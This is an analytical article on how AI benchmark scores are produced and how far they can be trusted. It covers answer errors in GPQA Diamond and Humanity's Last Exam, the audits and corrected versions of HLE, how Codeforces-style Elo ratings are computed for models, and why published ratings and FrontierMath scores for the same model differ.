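GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond when the benchmark was released, which corresponds to knowing about 19% of the answers under the guessing formula. In late 2026, Artificial Analysis ranks GPT-6 Astra first with 96.3%. LLM Reference's *GPQA* lists 96.4% for Gemini 4 Argon, from an October run by Epoch AI. Both scores correspond to about seven wrong answers out of 198, and they differ by less than one question.

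Small differences in testing affect GPQA Diamond scores. Vals AI gives Gemini 3.1 Pro 95.45%, while Artificial Analysis gave it 94.1% in June, according to LabIndex. That gap is larger than the one between first and third place on Vals AI's list. Vals AI no longer runs Diamond on new models because it considers the benchmark saturated.

Faulty questions also limit the scores. If a share e of the questions is faulty, and a perfect solver happens to match the official answer on a share g of those, the highest score to expect is

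1 − e(1 − g).

LabIndex cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 8% of Diamond, or 16 questions, may be invalid. If a perfect solver matched the official answer on a quarter of these by luck, it would score 94%.

The leading models are already above this. A model that scores 96.3% must have matched the official answer on more than half of the invalid questions, even if it got every valid one right. Epoch AI may have overestimated how many questions are invalid. It may also be that ambiguous questions often still have one option that looks best, or that the models saw the answers in training, since the questions have been public for years. A lead of a few points near the top of Diamond is therefore poor evidence that a model is better at science.

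### Humanity's Last Exam and its filter

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) designed *Humanity's Last Exam* to be too hard for models of the time to pass. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, organised the work, and almost 1,000 people contributed questions. The public exam has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects, from quantum mechanics to classical ballet. *Nature* published the study in January 2026 (University of Sydney, 2026).

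About three quarters of the questions need a short exact answer, and the rest are multiple choice with at least five options. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird supports. Another describes a random process on a graph (a network of points joined by lines) and asks for which kinds of graph the process always settles into a uniform distribution.

Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam competed for $500,000 in prizes and could become co-authors of the paper. Before submitting a question, they had to test it on several leading models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1. An exact-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could pass with one model right, to allow for a lucky guess. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts passed and went on to human reviewers.

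The filter made low scores inevitable at first. GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the finished exam and o1 scored 8.0%. Because o1's answers vary between attempts, it got some questions right that it had previously failed. Phan and colleagues warn that small changes in scores near zero are not strong evidence of progress. The filter also puts the models used in it at a disadvantage, since it removes questions they could answer but keeps ones that other models could have answered.

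Keeping only the questions that models fail can also greatly increase the share of wrong official answers. Models nearly always disagree with a wrong official answer, whether or not they can solve the question, so a faulty question nearly always passes. Suppose that 5% of the 70,000 attempts, or 3,500, had a wrong official answer. If all of these passed, they would make up 27% of the 13,000 survivors. This share rises as models improve, because fewer sound questions survive. Selection for GPQA Diamond instead reduces the share of wrong answers, because a question stays in only if specialists agree with its official answer.

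Reviewers could have removed the faulty questions, but they did not have to check a solution if that would take more than five minutes. The organisers later paid the public for error reports and recruited students from leading US universities to solve a sample of the questions in full.

### The FutureHouse audit and the organisers' reply

In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published an audit of HLE's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. It used one of its agents and independent experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse also released a smaller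 set of questions it had checked.

An HLE answer that contradicts the literature may still be correct. Papers can be mistaken, and HLE deliberately includes questions based on contributors' own laboratory experience, which outsiders may be unable to check.

The organisers made this argument in a later version of their paper and published their own estimates. After auditing 300 questions, they corrected or removed similar problems elsewhere in the exam and audited another 300. They estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the official answers in the public set, and with about 18% of those in biology, chemistry and health.

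The estimates differ partly because the two sides count errors differently. The organisers used several reviewers and let each question's writer respond. When they counted every question on which even one expert dissented, their estimate rose from 18% to 25%, much closer to FutureHouse's. Phan and colleagues defend using several reviewers because one sometimes knew a decisive fact, such as a result in a decades-old paper, that the others had missed. This is a good reason not to rely on a single dissenter, but question writers have an interest in defending their questions, so the organisers' method could also miss some errors.

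Even 15.4% of 2,500 is about 385 questions. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a separate study of how models reason through physics problems, found a similar rate. Of the 99 HLE questions it examined closely, 16 had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible.

### Corrected versions

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba, the Chinese developer of the Qwen models, tried to repair the whole exam. Experts and several models checked each question, and two independent teams proposed repairs for the faulty ones. They accepted 668 questions unchanged and revised 1,143, while 689 remained uncertain.

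This doesn't mean that 73% of the official answers were wrong. Many revisions changed only the explanation that accompanies the answer, which has no effect on scores, or fixed the formatting. The table shows accuracy on text-only questions, in percent. The last two columns cover only those where the question or the answer changed:

| Model | All, original | All, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
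|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |

GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the changed questions and 10 overall, which implies that these questions make up about a quarter of the text-only exam.

After correction, every model did better on the changed questions than on the exam as a whole. We would expect this if many of these questions had passed the filter because their official answers were wrong, not because they were hard. The scores may also be higher because the repair teams used model answers as supporting evidence, which could have moved some official answers towards the answers models tend to give. Human experts made the final decisions, but we can't tell from higher scores alone whether those decisions were right.

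One example concerns speculative decoding, a way to speed up a language model. A fast draft model proposes tokens, and the main model accepts each one with a probability of

min(1, P_main/P_draft),

where the two P's are the probabilities that the models give the token. The question asked for the expected acceptance rate when the same model plays both roles. The official answer was "less than 1", because graphics processors round the numbers slightly differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is what the formula gives. The old answer is defensible for real hardware, so the question was arguably ambiguous. Either way, the exam had penalised models for the textbook answer.

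Wrong official answers also made the models look more overconfident than they were. Models taking HLE must state their confidence, and the calibration error measures how far that confidence is from their accuracy. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 after correction.

The organisers maintain their own updated version, HLE-Rolling. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* describes a release from September 17, 2026, which includes corrections and replaces some easy questions with harder ones from a private set. Scores on this release are therefore not directly comparable with those on the original exam. Artificial Analysis also lists HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions.

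### HLE scores in 2026

The top model on Scale Labs' leaderboard scores 54.8% on the original exam, with a 95% interval of about two points either way. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*, which uses only the 2,158 text questions, has Claude Fable 5 at 55.5% and Claude Opus 5 at 54.9%. That leaderboard predates models such as Claude Fable 5.2.

The two-point interval doesn't account for errors in the official answers, which could matter much more. If 15.4% of the questions are faulty and models never match their official answers, the highest possible score is about 85%, and a model that scores 55.5% is solving about 66% of the sound questions. If a quarter are faulty, it is solving 74% of the sound questions. Models may therefore be closer to the highest possible score on HLE than they appear.

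Neither leaderboard lists any tools given to the models, so these are best read as scores without tools. A model with web search could look up an obscure fact or even find the published answer. Its score would measure something different, so it should be reported separately. To reduce this problem, the organisers compared models with and without search, checked by hand the questions that a model answered correctly only with search, and removed those with easily found answers. Scores without tools hardly changed after the removal.

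HLE has no human baseline. Almost nobody could answer questions about both hummingbird anatomy and random processes on graphs, so a score of 55% is probably far above what any individual would get. Specialists answering only questions in their own field might do much better than the models. Phan and colleagues say that a high score would suggest expert-level performance on closed academic questions, but not an ability to do independent research.

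### Recall, reasoning and elimination

A model can get a question right by recalling a fact, working through several steps or ruling out the other options, and neither exam's total score shows how often it used each method.

A good deal of HLE tests recall. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* began with 144 text-only physics questions that required an exact answer and kept the 99 that needed several steps of physical reasoning. The rest, nearly a third, included questions about the exponents in little-known theories. HLE-Diamond makes the distinction explicit, with half of its questions on knowledge and half on reasoning.

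In OpenAI's results on GPQA Diamond, o1 beat GPT-4o, an earlier model that doesn't write out long reasoning, by 33 points in physics, 25 in chemistry and 8 in biology. Longer reasoning should help more with a derivation than with a missing fact, so the biology questions may depend more on recall. The evidence is limited, because the two models also differ in their training and the way the subject scores combine implies that only about a tenth of the questions are in biology.

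Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score on a mathematics contest from 74% to 83%, but on Diamond only from 77.3% to 78.0%. Voting corrects only mistakes that vary between attempts, so most of o1's remaining errors on Diamond must have been the same each time, as they would be if the model lacked a fact or misunderstood the question, or if the official answer was wrong.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues removed the answer options to measure how much they help models (*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, 2025). They kept the 126 Diamond questions that two human annotators judged to be clear without options and to have a single correct answer. Models answered in their own words, and another model checked whether each answer meant the same as the official one. Accuracy fell by more than 20%, and the best of the 17 models scored 60%. The models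 were from 2025 or earlier, so current leaders might score much higher.

Blind guessing can't explain all of the drop. A model that can answer 60% of the questions would score 70% by guessing on the rest, so guessing would account for only half of a 20-point drop. Chandak and colleagues found that models usually begin by solving the question without using the options. If their result isn't among the options, they try again or consider each option in turn. A model can therefore detect a mistake by checking its result against the options, which a scientist working on a new problem can't do.

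Options can also give away the answer through their wording. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to choose the right option without seeing the question. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test with ten options per question, and 34% on SuperGPQA, a larger set that its makers wrote with help from language models. Random guessing would score 10% on either test. GPQA's designers took steps to avoid such clues. On HLE, random guessing would score less than 5%, because only 24% of the questions have options and each of those has at least five.

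Removing the answer options from Diamond also changed the models' ranking. Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, fell sharply, while some small commercial models, such as GPT-4.1 nano, moved up. A buyer who needs a model to answer scientific questions without options could therefore choose the wrong one from the standard leaderboard.

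## CodeElo: giving a model a rating on the human scale

Programming contests allow a comparison with people that Humanity's Last Exam can't, because many people attempt the same problems under the same conditions. On Codeforces, a website that hosts such contests, entrants have a few hours to write programs that solve a set of problems, and the site rates them by where they finish. Testers can calculate a rating for a model too by working out where it would have finished.

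CodeElo, a benchmark from January 2025, standardized this method. The top model in its first results was rated 1578. Developers now publish ratings above 3400, higher than those of almost everyone on the site. How well such a rating measures programming ability depends on how the tester simulated the contests.

### From Elo's formula to Codeforces

The Elo formula gives the chance that contestant A does better than contestant B, based on their ratings R_A and R_B:

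P = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A leads by 400 points, the exponent is −1 and P is 1/1.1, so A should do better 10 times in 11. With a 200-point lead, A should do better about 76% of the time. In chess, which has draws, the formula predicts A's average score, counting a draw as half a win, according to notes from the University at Buffalo.

Predictions depend only on the difference between ratings, so adding 1000 points to everyone's rating would leave every prediction the same. A rating is therefore meaningful only relative to the other contestants' ratings.

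Codeforces extends the formula to contests with many entrants by applying it to every pair. *Open Codeforces Rating System*, by the site's creator, MikeMirzayanov (2015), describes the calculation. Before a contest, the site works out each entrant's expected rank, which is 1 plus the sum of the other entrants' chances of finishing ahead. In one 2015 contest, a competitor called tourist, rated 3503, had an expected rank of about 1.7, while Petr, rated 3029, had an expected rank of about 10.7.

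After the contest, the site takes the geometric mean of each entrant's expected and actual ranks. It finds the rating that would have given the entrant that expected rank, and moves their rating halfway towards it. For example, someone expected to come 100th who comes 25th moves halfway towards the rating of someone expected to come 50th. A further adjustment limits rating inflation. WasylF, a Codeforces user, compared the formula's probabilities with the results of rounds 200 to 350 and thought the fit looked good.

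Points matter only because they determine the order of finish. In many contests, a problem is worth fewer points as time passes. According to *Performance Ratings vs Ratings of Solvable Problems for the Recent GPT Models* (raoxj, 2024), a solution in the last minute of a three-hour contest earns about 52% of the full value, and each failed attempt at a problem that is eventually solved deducts 50 points. Other contests rank people by the number of problems solved and break ties by time and failed attempts. In both formats, someone who solves the easy problems quickly can finish well ahead of someone who solves the same ones slowly.

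### Turning a rank into a rating

A person's Codeforces rating builds up over many contests. A performance rating describes a single one: it is the rating at which a contestant's expected rank equals the rank actually obtained. If a model finishes in place m against n people with ratings r_1 to r_n, its performance rating is the R that solves

m = 1 + Σ 1/(1 + 10^((R − r_i)/400)).

Each term in the sum is the chance that person i beats the model. The 1 is needed because a contestant whom nobody beats has rank 1. Every term falls as R rises, so a simple search can find the R whose expected rank matches the actual one. If a guess for R gives an expected rank worse than the actual rank, the next guess should be higher.

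Suppose that five people have ratings of 1200, 1600, 2000, 2400 and 2800, and that a model comes third. The table shows each person's chance of beating the model for three guesses at its rating:

| Person's rating | Model at 2000 | Model at 2200 | Model at 2400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1200 | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 1600 | 9% | 3% | 1% |
| 2000 | 50% | 24% | 9% |
| 2400 | 91% | 76% | 50% |
| 2800 | 99% | 97% | 91% |
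| Model's expected rank | 3.50 | 3.00 | 2.51 |

The model's performance rating is therefore about 2200, halfway between the people with ratings of 2000 and 2400.

The 1 is easy to forget. MikeMirzayanov's own post omitted it at first and was later corrected. *When Elo Lies* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a study of how testers rate models on Codeforces, cites an earlier study for the method and prints the formula without the 1. Taken literally, this version gives every contestant the rating they would get for finishing one place lower. In the example, the model in third place would get about 1800 instead of 2200. A model in first place would get about 2615, although it had beaten someone rated 2800. One place hardly matters in the middle of a large contest, but it can matter a lot near the top, where the best models now finish.

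With the correct formula, a model in first place has no finite rating. People's chances of beating the model would have to sum to zero, but at any finite rating each person has some chance. In the example, a rating of 3200 gives an expected rank of 1.10, 3600 gives 1.01 and 4000 gives 1.001, so a higher rating always fits better. A program that searches only between fixed limits will therefore return the upper limit, which its programmer chose. *Solvita* (2026), a system for contest programming, uses this kind of search over what it describes as a wide interval compatible with Codeforces.

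Codeforces avoids the problem for people by taking the geometric mean of their actual and expected ranks. If tourist had won with an expected rank of 1.7, the mean would have been 1.3, which corresponds to a finite rating.

### CodeElo's procedure and first results

Simulating a Codeforces contest requires judging the model's programs, but the site does not publish all its tests. Programs that pass the few published examples may still fail on unusual inputs. Some problems also accept many answers, so they need a special checking program. Zheng and colleagues used language models to write the missing tests and the checkers. They excluded 111 problems whose answers they could not verify, which left 37 of the 79 contests complete.

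CodeElo avoids this by submitting the model's programs to Codeforces itself, which judges them like anyone else's. This makes the verdicts more reliable. *CodeElo*, the public code from Alibaba's Qwen team, includes the rating calculation, so other testers can check which formula they are using. The test is harder for outsiders to repeat, however, because they must sign an agreement to use the automatic submission system, partly to comply with Codeforces' policies.

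The model gets up to eight tries at each problem. CodeElo works out where the model would have placed among the people who entered the contest, converts that place into a performance rating and averages the ratings over many contests. Averaging reduces the effect of one lucky or unlucky contest. But if the model comes first in any contest, its rating for that contest is infinite, which makes the average infinite too.

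The first results covered 30 open models and three proprietary ones. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, had a rating of 1578, about the 89th percentile of human participants. This result is now mainly of historical interest, because newer models have far higher ratings.

### OpenAI's estimates for o1 and o3

OpenAI published its own estimates in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). One of the models, o1-ioi, was a version of o1 with extra training for the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students:

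| Model and method | Estimated rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public examples | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi, full selection method | 2214 | 98th |
| o3, early version | 2724 | 99.8th |

All three o1-ioi results come from the same model. Better selection among its answers added 407 points, so these ratings partly measure the harness.

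OpenAI simulated 12 Codeforces contests held between December 2023 and August 2024, after the cut-off for the models' training data. All were open to Division 1, the site's group of higher-rated entrants. OpenAI also searched the training data for the test problems, and submitted some solutions to the site by hand to check that its own tests gave the same verdicts.

For each problem, o3 wrote 1,162 programs. A learned scoring function ranked them, and the harness submitted up to ten. On one problem in January 2024, only 6 of the 1,162 programs were correct. Ten programs chosen at random would have included a correct one about 5% of the time, but with the scoring function's ranking, the second submission was correct.

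OpenAI needed a separate rule for speed because a model can work on all the problems at once. For each problem o3 solved, it received the median score of the people who solved that problem after the same number of failed attempts. According to OpenAI, using o3's real speed on a large computing cluster would have produced a higher rating.

OpenAI then chose the single rating that made o3's ranks in the 12 contests most likely. CodeElo instead finds a rating for each contest and averages these ratings. OpenAI tested its method on human contestants and found that it recovered their known ratings.

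### Who still reports these ratings in 2026

DeepSeek, Google and NVIDIA have all used Codeforces ratings in 2026, but their methods differ. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report for a family of open models, gives the largest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a rating of 3206 at its highest reasoning setting. The report lists GPT-5.4 at 3168 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 3052 in the same table.

DeepSeek used 14 Division 1 contests from May to November 2025, with 114 problems and tests written by experts. The model produced 32 programs per problem, and the harness submitted ten of them in random order, following OpenAI's rule for speed. DeepSeek averaged the rating over all possible selections and orders, then over the contests.

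Random selection makes this a harder test than OpenAI's method. If only one of the 32 programs is correct, the ten submissions include it 31% of the time. Longer reasoning raised the same model's rating by 287 points, from 2919 at the next lower reasoning setting.

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimated a rating for a small open model from NVIDIA. It used 40 contests and allowed up to eight submissions per problem, the same limit as CodeElo.

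Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* reports a rating of 3455. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026), the test used 222 problems from contests between April and October 2025, all with difficulty ratings above 1500, and the model had one attempt at each. Google DeepMind does not describe ranking the model against contestants, so the rating may be based on the difficulty of the problems the model solved.

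*OpenDeepThink* (2026) shows how such a calculation works. Codeforces rates problems on the same scale as contestants, so the Elo formula can treat a problem as an opponent. A contestant has an even chance of solving a problem with the same rating. The tester chooses the rating that best fits the model's record of solved and failed problems. The method ignores speed and needs no human contestants except those whose results set the difficulty ratings. Resampling the problems, as METR does with its tasks, gives a confidence interval.

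When a model gets a perfect score, no finite R fits best, as happens when it finishes first in a contest. *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving* (2026) adds a prior, which is an assumption, made before the test, about which ratings are plausible. The prior keeps the rating finite, but when a model solves nearly every problem, the rating depends heavily on that assumption.

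Ratings can also become very sensitive to each additional problem solved when a model fails only a few. *Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) tested a harness from Google Research that runs many agents together. On its set of 222 Codeforces problems, solving 213 gives a rating of 3918, and solving 218 gives 4263. The five extra problems, about 2% of the set, add 345 points. Five problems are little evidence for a lead that size, which under the Elo formula means winning about 88% of the time.

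Because of these differences, we can't safely conclude that Gemini 3 Deep Think, rated 3455, is better at contests than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rated 3206. Zheng and colleagues found that changes in the test can shift even a single model's rating by hundreds of points.

### What a rating predicts

If OpenAI's estimated rating of 2724 for o3 is right, the model should finish ahead of a person rated 2324 about 10 times in 11. This prediction may fail for different kinds of contests or entrants, or without the same selection from 1,162 programs. *Solvita* likewise presents its own estimates as comparisons within particular contests, not as official Codeforces ratings.

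Headlines often use a percentile instead of a rating. *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving* reports that a rating of 1600 is in the top 11% of active Codeforces participants, 2400 is in the top 1%, and 2700 is above about 99.9% of them. Concluding from a rating of 2400 that a model is a better programmer than 99% of people requires several further assumptions.

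The percentile compares the model with active Codeforces participants, who are a small and unusual group. Beating 99% of the general population would be much easier, because most people can't program at all. The percentile also can't show where the model would rank among professional programmers, many of whom never enter contests.

Even within Codeforces, a percentile depends on which users the list includes. In comments on MikeMirzayanov's first post about ratings, users report that new accounts start near zero and receive bonus points over their first six contests. Including these newcomers raises everyone else's percentile. However, people who register for a contest but submit nothing keep their old rating, so they can look at the problems and leave if they seem too hard. A simulated model is at a disadvantage because it doesn't have this option.

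The comparison group also changes over time. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) explains that a Codeforces rating measures a contestant's standing relative to the others, so it does not rise if everyone improves by the same amount. A rating of 2700 in 2026 may therefore represent more or less skill than it did in 2024.

Speed could make a model look more capable than it is. In December 2024, before OpenAI published its method, raoxj calculated which problems a model would need to solve to match a performance rating of 2727, which OpenAI had announced for o3. The calculation assumed that the model either solved a problem on its first attempt, within the first minute, or never solved it. In three recent Division 1-only contests, the model would need to solve every problem rated up to 1600 or 1700 and have a 69–83% chance of solving one rated between 2100 and 2400. On these assumptions, raoxj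 concluded that the model's reasoning would be closer to that of a person rated 2200 or 2300.

OpenAI's later results show that this explanation does not fit o3. OpenAI scored o3 as if it worked at the median speed of human solvers, so answering instantly gave it no advantage. It also solved many hard problems, including 8 of the 11 rated from 2700 to 2900 in the 12 contests. Raoxj's objection still matters for any test that counts the model's real speed.

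Those 8 solutions depended heavily on extra attempts. Across the 11 problems, a single program from o3 was correct only about 29% of the time on average. People can also resubmit after a failure, with the same point penalty, so ten submissions alone don't give o3 an unfair advantage. But no person can write 1,162 complete programs for one problem and choose among them. Someone who asks o3 for one program should expect worse results than its contest rating suggests.

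Human contestants and o3 also received slightly different feedback. During a contest, people see only whether their program passes a set of preliminary tests, and it may fail the full tests afterwards. OpenAI let o3 keep submitting until a program passed the full tests. OpenAI considers the effect small because the preliminary tests in Division 1 are usually strong and o3 seldom failed many times before succeeding.

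A model's rating can also hide an unusual mix of strengths and weaknesses. In the same 12 contests, o3 solved a problem rated 3400 but failed one rated 2000, for which only one of its 1,162 programs was correct. By the Elo formula, a contestant rated 2724 should solve the easier problem about 98% of the time and the harder one about 2% of the time. The rating is a reasonable summary of o3's results over many problems but a poor guide to whether it will solve a particular one.

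Altogether, o3 solved 73 of the 102 problems (72%). OpenAI estimated that it would rank among the top 200 active participants, while the best people solved more than 85% of the problems in the contests they entered. These results are strong evidence that o3 was very good at contests, given enough attempts, but much weaker evidence about other programming work, because contest problems, like METR's tasks, are self-contained and clearly specified.

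### Ratings on chatbot leaderboards

Chatbot leaderboards also use Elo-style ratings, but they rate only the models, and people act as judges. On Chatbot Arena, the best-known early example, a visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Each vote counts as a game between the two models. A 100-point lead means voters should prefer the higher-rated model about 64% of the time, if ties count as half a vote.

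Such a rating can't show what percentage of people a model outperforms. It also measures something different from a contest rating, because voters may prefer a clear, friendly answer that contains a mistake, while a program on Codeforces fails if a test exposes a mistake.

The two kinds of number can look alike, especially when "Elo" is the only label. *DeepSeek-V4* reports an Elo score from GDPval-AA, a separate benchmark, alongside the Codeforces ratings. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1554 on GDPval-AA and 3206 on Codeforces, while GPT-5.4 has 1674 and 3168, so the two models rank in opposite orders on the two scales. Each scale has its own arbitrary starting point, so the 1,652-point difference between DeepSeek-V4-Pro's scores does not measure how much better it is at contests than at the GDPval-AA tasks.

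## DeepSeek-R1 and o3: one model, two published scores

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a Codeforces rating of 2,029 for its model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and a rating of 1,530 for the same model a few months later. By the Elo formula, a contestant rated 2,029 should finish ahead of one rated 1,530 about 95% of the time. OpenAI's o3 also has two very different scores on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems, but Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, later measured about 10%. In each case, the names of the model and the benchmark stayed the same while other parts of the test changed.

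### DeepSeek-R1's two ratings

The first rating comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper that introduced the model. DeepSeek took the problems from 10 Division 2 contests, which are for lower-rated entrants than Division 1, and had experts write the tests. The second rating comes from the documentation for an updated model, DeepSeek-R1-0528, which lists the old model beside the new one. The ratings row is labeled "Codeforces-Div1" in the copy that NVIDIA hosts.

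| | Original paper | Documentation for the update |
|---|---|---|
| R1's rating | 2,029 | 1,530 |
| Contests | 10 from Division 2 | Division 1 |
| Longest answer allowed | 32,768 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
| Answers sampled per problem | 16 | 16 |

A higher token limit normally helps a reasoning model, so it probably doesn't explain the drop. The change of division is a more likely explanation. It also affects how to read the update's rating of 1,930. That rating is 400 points above the 1,530 listed for R1 in the same row, but comparing it with the 2,029 in the original paper would suggest that the update had made the model 99 points worse.

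The division can affect a model's rating even though the Elo formula adjusts for the strength of the other entrants. The formula uses one number to predict a contestant's chances against everyone, but models have uneven abilities. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025), a benchmark of contest problems, rated R1 separately for each type of contest. Its ratings ranged from 1055 in contests that combine Divisions 1 and 2 to 1522 in Division 3. R1 did slightly better in Division 1 (1319) than in Division 2 (1191), the opposite of DeepSeek's result. The division alone may therefore not account for the 499 points, and the particular contests, the tests or the rules for submitting programs could have contributed.

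Those rules vary between developers. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company StepFun, uses 53 Division 2 problems and eight attempts at each. It assumes that the model submits every solution at the start of the contest, so the model, unlike the human contestants, loses no points for time.

### Changing one setting at a time

Zheng and colleagues cite R1's two ratings as the motivation for *When Elo Lies*, their study of how much such settings matter. They used 260 problems from 37 contests held between February and September 2025. They took 649 example tests from the problem pages, then had language models write more inputs and used the official solutions to get the correct outputs. This gave them 13,691 tests in total, or about 53 per problem.

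They tested five models with reasoning switched on: DeepSeek V3.1, Qwen3-235B, MiniMax-M2, Kimi K2 and o4-mini. Each experiment used only eight of the contests, two from each of the site's four divisions, which range from Division 1 (hardest) to Division 4 (easiest).

| Setting changed | Largest difference in rating | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Order of submissions | 394 points in one contest | Qwen3-235B |
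| Division | 1,122 points between two-contest averages | DeepSeek V3.1 |
| Repeated run | 349 points in the average over eight contests | MiniMax-M2 |

The order in which the harness submits a model's programs can affect the score, because a contestant who solves a problem loses points for each earlier failed attempt. Suppose a model writes nine programs for a problem worth 1,500 points and only one is correct. If the harness submits the correct program first, the model loses no points for failed attempts. If it submits the same nine programs with the correct one last, the model loses 400 points, 50 for each of the eight failures.

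Zheng and colleagues compared these two extremes, with every success first or every failure first. A harness that submits programs in random order would usually land somewhere between them. If c of n programs are correct, the average number of failures before the first success is

(n − c)/(c + 1).

For one correct program out of nine, this gives four failures, halfway between the best order (zero) and the worst (eight). For three correct programs it gives 1.5, although the worst order has six. The 394 points are therefore an upper limit on how much a careless choice of order could change the rating in these tests. The average effect was much smaller. For DeepSeek V3.1 it was 17 points with three programs per problem and 70 with nine. Averaging the rating over all possible orders, as DeepSeek did for *DeepSeek-V4*, removes this source of error.

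The division experiment produced the largest rating difference but is the hardest to interpret. DeepSeek V3.1 averaged 2070 in Division 2 and 948 in Division 4. Its two Division 2 ratings were 2242 and 1898, so changing the contest within one division moved the rating by 344 points. Two contests per division are too few to reliably separate the effect of the division from the effect of the particular contests used.

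The models also did best in different divisions. Kimi K2 averaged 2388.5 in Division 1 and 1500.5 in Division 4. DeepSeek V3.1 had ratings of only 1098 and 909 in its two Division 1 contests, far below its Division 2 ratings. Therefore, no fixed correction could convert a Division 2 rating into a Division 1 rating for every model.

Division 1 results can be extreme because a model may solve only one problem or none. MiniMax-M2 averaged 2054 there, with a standard deviation of 1352. For two contests, those figures correspond to ratings of about 3010 and 1098. The lower rating matches DeepSeek V3.1's in one of the same contests, so 1098 may be the rating for solving nothing in that contest. Last place, like first place, has no finite performance rating, so a rating near the bottom depends on details such as how the tester treats ties.

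In the experiment with repeated runs, DeepSeek V3.1 solved one problem in a Division 1 contest in one run and none in another, and its ratings for that contest differed by 1,348 points. Averaged over eight contests, that difference changes the model's rating by about 169 points. MiniMax-M2 averaged 1832 in its first run, 1503 in the second and 1483 in the third. Kimi K2's three averages were all between 1919 and 1948, so the noise in one model's rating is a poor guide to the noise in another's.

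### Weaknesses of the study

The benchmark has 37 contests, but the published effects come from eight of them. Only three of the 37 are Division 1 contests, and the paper's counts for the four divisions add up to 35, not 37. A repeat with ten or more contests per division would give a much better estimate of how much the division matters.

The tests are another source of error. If they miss an unusual input, a faulty program passes and the rating is too high, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. The tests could also fail a valid program. To find problems with several valid answers, Zheng and colleagues ran three accepted solutions and compared the outputs. Where the outputs differed, DeepSeek-R1-0528 wrote a program to check the answers. If all three happened to agree on such a problem, the benchmark would treat their answer as the only correct one. StepFun checked its own test cases by running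 correct and failed submissions from the original contests through them, which would be useful here too.

The experiments on divisions and repeated runs also used the worst order of submissions, with three programs per problem. This lowers the ratings, but it affects both sides of each comparison, so it distorts the differences between ratings less.

The main result holds despite these weaknesses, because the order effect follows from the scoring rules and the run-to-run differences were measured on identical problems. The study's results make a 500-point difference unsurprising when the contests change, but they don't establish why R1's rating fell. Zheng and colleagues didn't test the original R1, and they describe the two ratings as belonging to the same model version without mentioning that the contests came from different divisions.

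### o3 on FrontierMath

FrontierMath consists of original, unpublished problems that usually take a specialist several hours. A model can reason at length and run Python code before it submits a short Python function that returns the answer. A program checks the result. When Epoch AI launched the benchmark in November 2024, with 300 problems in three tiers of difficulty, leading models solved less than 2%.

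That December, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said on a livestream that o3 exceeded 25% in "aggressive test-time compute settings", as BusinessGhana reports. OpenAI released o3 to the public on April 16, 2025. Two days later, Epoch AI published its own results, which put the model at about 10%, according to Crouse (2025) in *OpenAI’s o3*. OpenAI's December results had also included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's. The announcement was therefore not false, but its highest score attracted the attention.

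The gap of about 15 points is too large to be due to chance. The standard error is about 3.2 points for OpenAI's score of 25% on 180 problems and 1.8 points for Epoch AI's score of 10% on 290. Together, these give a standard error of 3.7 points for the difference.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests three possible reasons for the gap: OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, it may have used more test-time compute, and the problems were different. The different problems alone are probably not enough to explain it. A score of 10% on 290 problems means about 29 correct answers. Even if OpenAI's 180 problems all remained in the later collection and included all 29 that o3 solved, its score on the 180 would be 16%. Counting ten further problems that Epoch AI had made public as solved raises that only to 22%.

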